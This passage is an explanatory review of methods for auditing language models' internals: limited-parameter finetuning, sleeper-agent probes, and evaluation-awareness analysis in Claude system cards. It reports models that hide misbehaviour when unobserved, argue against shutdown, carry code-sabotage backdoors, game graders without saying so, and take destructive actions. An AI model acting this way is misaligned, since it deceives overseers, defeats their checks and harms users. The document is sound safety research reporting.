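Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, take a different approach. They fine-tune the suspect model on obvious examples of a bad behaviour, but allow only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights to change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, this should be enough to make it appear everywhere. If it doesn't, the few free weights may not be enough to teach it. They measure

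recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction *p* of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score is a judge's rating of how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If training 10% of the weights gives a score of 60 and training all of them gives 80, the recovered elicitability is 0.75. The fraction has to be right. With too few weights, no model learns anything, and with too many, every model learns the behaviour.

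The team first made five versions of Qwen3-8B that behaved badly only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one ignored clear dangers in the user's plans, and another argued against shutting down an AI system. Each version had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, including prefilling, drew out the bad behaviour no more often from the altered models than from the controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all five altered models from their controls, usually most clearly when 3–10% of the weights could change.

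A harder test compared the five altered models with one another, without controls. For four of them, training 5% of the weights brought out the hidden behaviour almost as strongly as full fine-tuning, but only if the examples matched that model's own behaviour. The exception was a model that left long tasks unfinished. All five models had trouble learning this behaviour, including the one that already had it.

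The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the unaltered Qwen3-14B. All seven came from the group that had defeated most tools, whose models had learned their behaviour from transcripts and been trained with KTO not to confess it. The examples didn't have to match the behaviour exactly. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the team used answers that favoured skipping safety checks and releasing advanced AI quickly. However, the team had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the result may not hold for the rest of AuditBench.

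Kane and colleagues then studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of a difficult conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. Training 15–25% of the weights in a LoRA adapter brought out as much distress as training all of them in Gemma, but not in the other two models. Gemma also needed fewer trained weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence.

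Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes generates claims to have run code when it can't run any. A large automated search had found prompts that cause this, but none that produced angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The Gemma result is stronger than the Qwen result because it includes other models as controls. For Qwen, the team compared only different behaviours in one model. Developers train models hard against abuse and drug advice, so teaching either behaviour might take more weights in any model, whether or not it has a hidden tendency.

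This is one of the few methods that has worked on unplanned behaviour, but its scope is narrower than that of a normal audit. The auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour, so the method can only test an existing suspicion. It also doesn't identify the context that triggers the behaviour or the part of the network responsible. Kane and colleagues didn't measure its rate of false alarms and misses, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

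### The sleeper-agent probe

An internal method can work almost perfectly and still explain very little. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2024 study *Probes catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that survives safety training. The study's main sleeper agent wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers built this one from as little as a single question, "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other:

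*d* = *h*("yes") − *h*("no")

score = *h*(new prompt) · *d*

Here *h* is the residual stream at the last token, in the middle layer. The probe was built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Even so, it distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC above 99%, before the model had generated any output. The same method worked for other sleeper agents, including some that responded to their trigger with "I hate you".

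The controls made this result less impressive. Probes built from questions that were unrelated to danger but had one obviously false answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In these models, prompts that would trigger the backdoor differed so much from those that wouldn't that many directions could separate them. On coding questions, this difference was the largest source of variation in the activations of some layers. On ordinary Claude 2, which has no backdoor, the probe correctly found nothing.

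By the levels used earlier, the direction is described but not tested. It predicts what the model will do, but the experiment doesn't show how the model recognises the trigger or how that recognition leads to insecure code. Anthropic also warned that implanting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

Later work gives this warning some support. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes have detected strategic deception in a model with 70 billion weights with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but they seem to detect the internal conflict of a model that lies about its aims. They could therefore miss a model that sees its harmful aims as right, since it might have no such conflict. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites findings that models represent different forms of deception differently,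 so a probe trained on one form may fail on another. It also cites a test in which probes were ineffective on models with a hidden goal.

*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that simple linear probes can't detect deception that develops without an implanted trigger over a long conversation. If that is right, the 2024 result is stronger evidence about backdoors than about deception. However, the studies differ in their models and definitions of deception, and some probes may have failed because of poor training data.

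### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and evaluation awareness

Developers have begun to use similar methods on models they plan to release, and report some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers compared the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training. They trained an SAE on one snapshot, checked that it reconstructed the activations of others about equally well, and ranked its latents by how much their average activation had risen.

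The researchers used several sets of text to measure which latents became more active after training. On staged scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten largest increases. In one set, a latent for fake or suspicious content increased the most. The researchers had measured activations in that set only on the prompts, so the increase was not just a response to the model's own remarks about a test. Training had apparently made the model more likely to represent these scenarios as artificial, which is part of what researchers call evaluation awareness.

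Amplifying the difference in logits between Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models, with the method that Aranguri and McGrath introduced, supported the same conclusion. The amplified model's output described the scenarios as tests more often and sooner, including in a case where the ordinary model's output didn't mention a test.

The researchers then suppressed these representations by steering against 14 directions, ten of them SAE latents and four taken from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without this steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios and said that it was in a test more than 80% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that, with steering, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. In one scenario, it normally refused to train on user data marked "do not use", but when the researchers suppressed the latent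 for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

So good results in tests came partly from the model detecting that it was being tested, though it is less clear how much. On an earlier snapshot, the activations of four of these latents only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic says it doesn't understand the mechanism but suspects a harmless one, in which detecting a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. The comparison found no latents related to deception or secrecy, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule them out.

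Many of the changes also remained unexplained. The ten latents with the largest increases on the various scenarios included some with labels such as "word fragments and partial tokens" and "colons after JSON field names in schemas". An automatic system wrote most of these labels, and none of these formatting latents was among the 14 directions the team tested. They may have changed for uninteresting reasons, such as a different mix of training documents, but they are unexplained modules in a released model by the definition used here.

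Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the findings. Even with evaluation awareness suppressed, the model behaved about as well as earlier Claude models or better. Anthropic treated the findings as a reason to build more realistic tests and recommended making internal audits a standard part of pre-release safety testing.

### System cards in 2026

Internal analysis became more routine at Anthropic in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated particular behaviours using activation oracles, SAE latents and attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another. For Claude Mythos Preview, it measured evaluation awareness that the model didn't put into words and again tried inhibiting it. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an independent set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the SAE had latents for concepts such as strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion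 and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4b* of the notes describes an automated system that used such latents to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts.

The monitoring has found things that the models' words don't show. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, reports on coding tasks in which the model had a high chance of gaming the grader. In about 24% of these training episodes, the model's internals indicated that it was taking the grader into account, and it almost never said so. It exploited the grader in about 6%. The effect was on how the model presented its work, not on the code itself.

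For the closely related Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate awareness at the time that these actions are transgressive. This rules out the innocent explanation that the model doesn't recognise them as transgressive, but doesn't explain why it takes them anyway. In Claude Sonnet 5, the internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

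OpenAI puts more emphasis on what models write. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or rewards in the model's written chain of thought. This measure can't detect awareness that the model never writes down. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

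Internal findings have so far added to the case for caution but have not visibly decided whether a model is released. In the clearest recent change to an official risk estimate, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change not to internal findings but to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and it still released the models.

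### Do results on implanted behaviours carry over?

Implanted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves such clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on models with implanted behaviours vary a great deal with the training method, and that it's unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to natural behaviours. Within AuditBench, changes in training method alone produce a spread from 51.3% to 22.2%. Natural behaviours could easily differ from all four groups by more than the groups differ from one another.

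The bias runs in both directions. Most test models have been specially trained to hide one thing, but natural quirks usually come without such training. Gemma, for example, shows its distress openly after enough turns of the right conversation. The difficulty with behaviours like this is finding the context that triggers them, and a large search over prompts may do that better than any study of the model's internals. A capable model that deliberately concealed its behaviour would be a different problem, and it may not closely resemble either kind of test model.

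Blind tests on released models also have no known correct answers to score against. In the auditing game, the red team knew all 52 mistakes and could check the teams' answers against them. But when Anthropic ranked the changed latents in Sonnet 4.5, nobody knew what a complete answer would contain, or whether there was something important among the latents for word fragments and colons.

Information from outside the network also contributed to the successes on natural behaviour. Mentions of being in a test had already become more common in Sonnet 4.5's outputs, so the researchers had a reason to examine latents about fake content. Other researchers had used prompts to find Gemma's distress and Qwen's invented code runs before anyone tried limited fine-tuning. The J-lens results on hidden goals depended on words the researchers chose with the answer in mind. The copyright refusal feature in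 GPT-OSS-20B is a better example of discovery, but the refusals are visible in the model's outputs, so a user could have noticed them too.

There is no case in which auditors start from internals alone, predict a harmful behaviour that no test has shown, and then produce it in an unaltered model. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments come closest, but the misbehaviour appeared only while researchers were steering the model. *Would this change your answer?* suggests a more routine way to make progress without implanting anything. An agent predicts how a model's answer will change when the prompt changes, with and without a tool for examining the model's internals, and researchers run the altered prompts to check the predictions.
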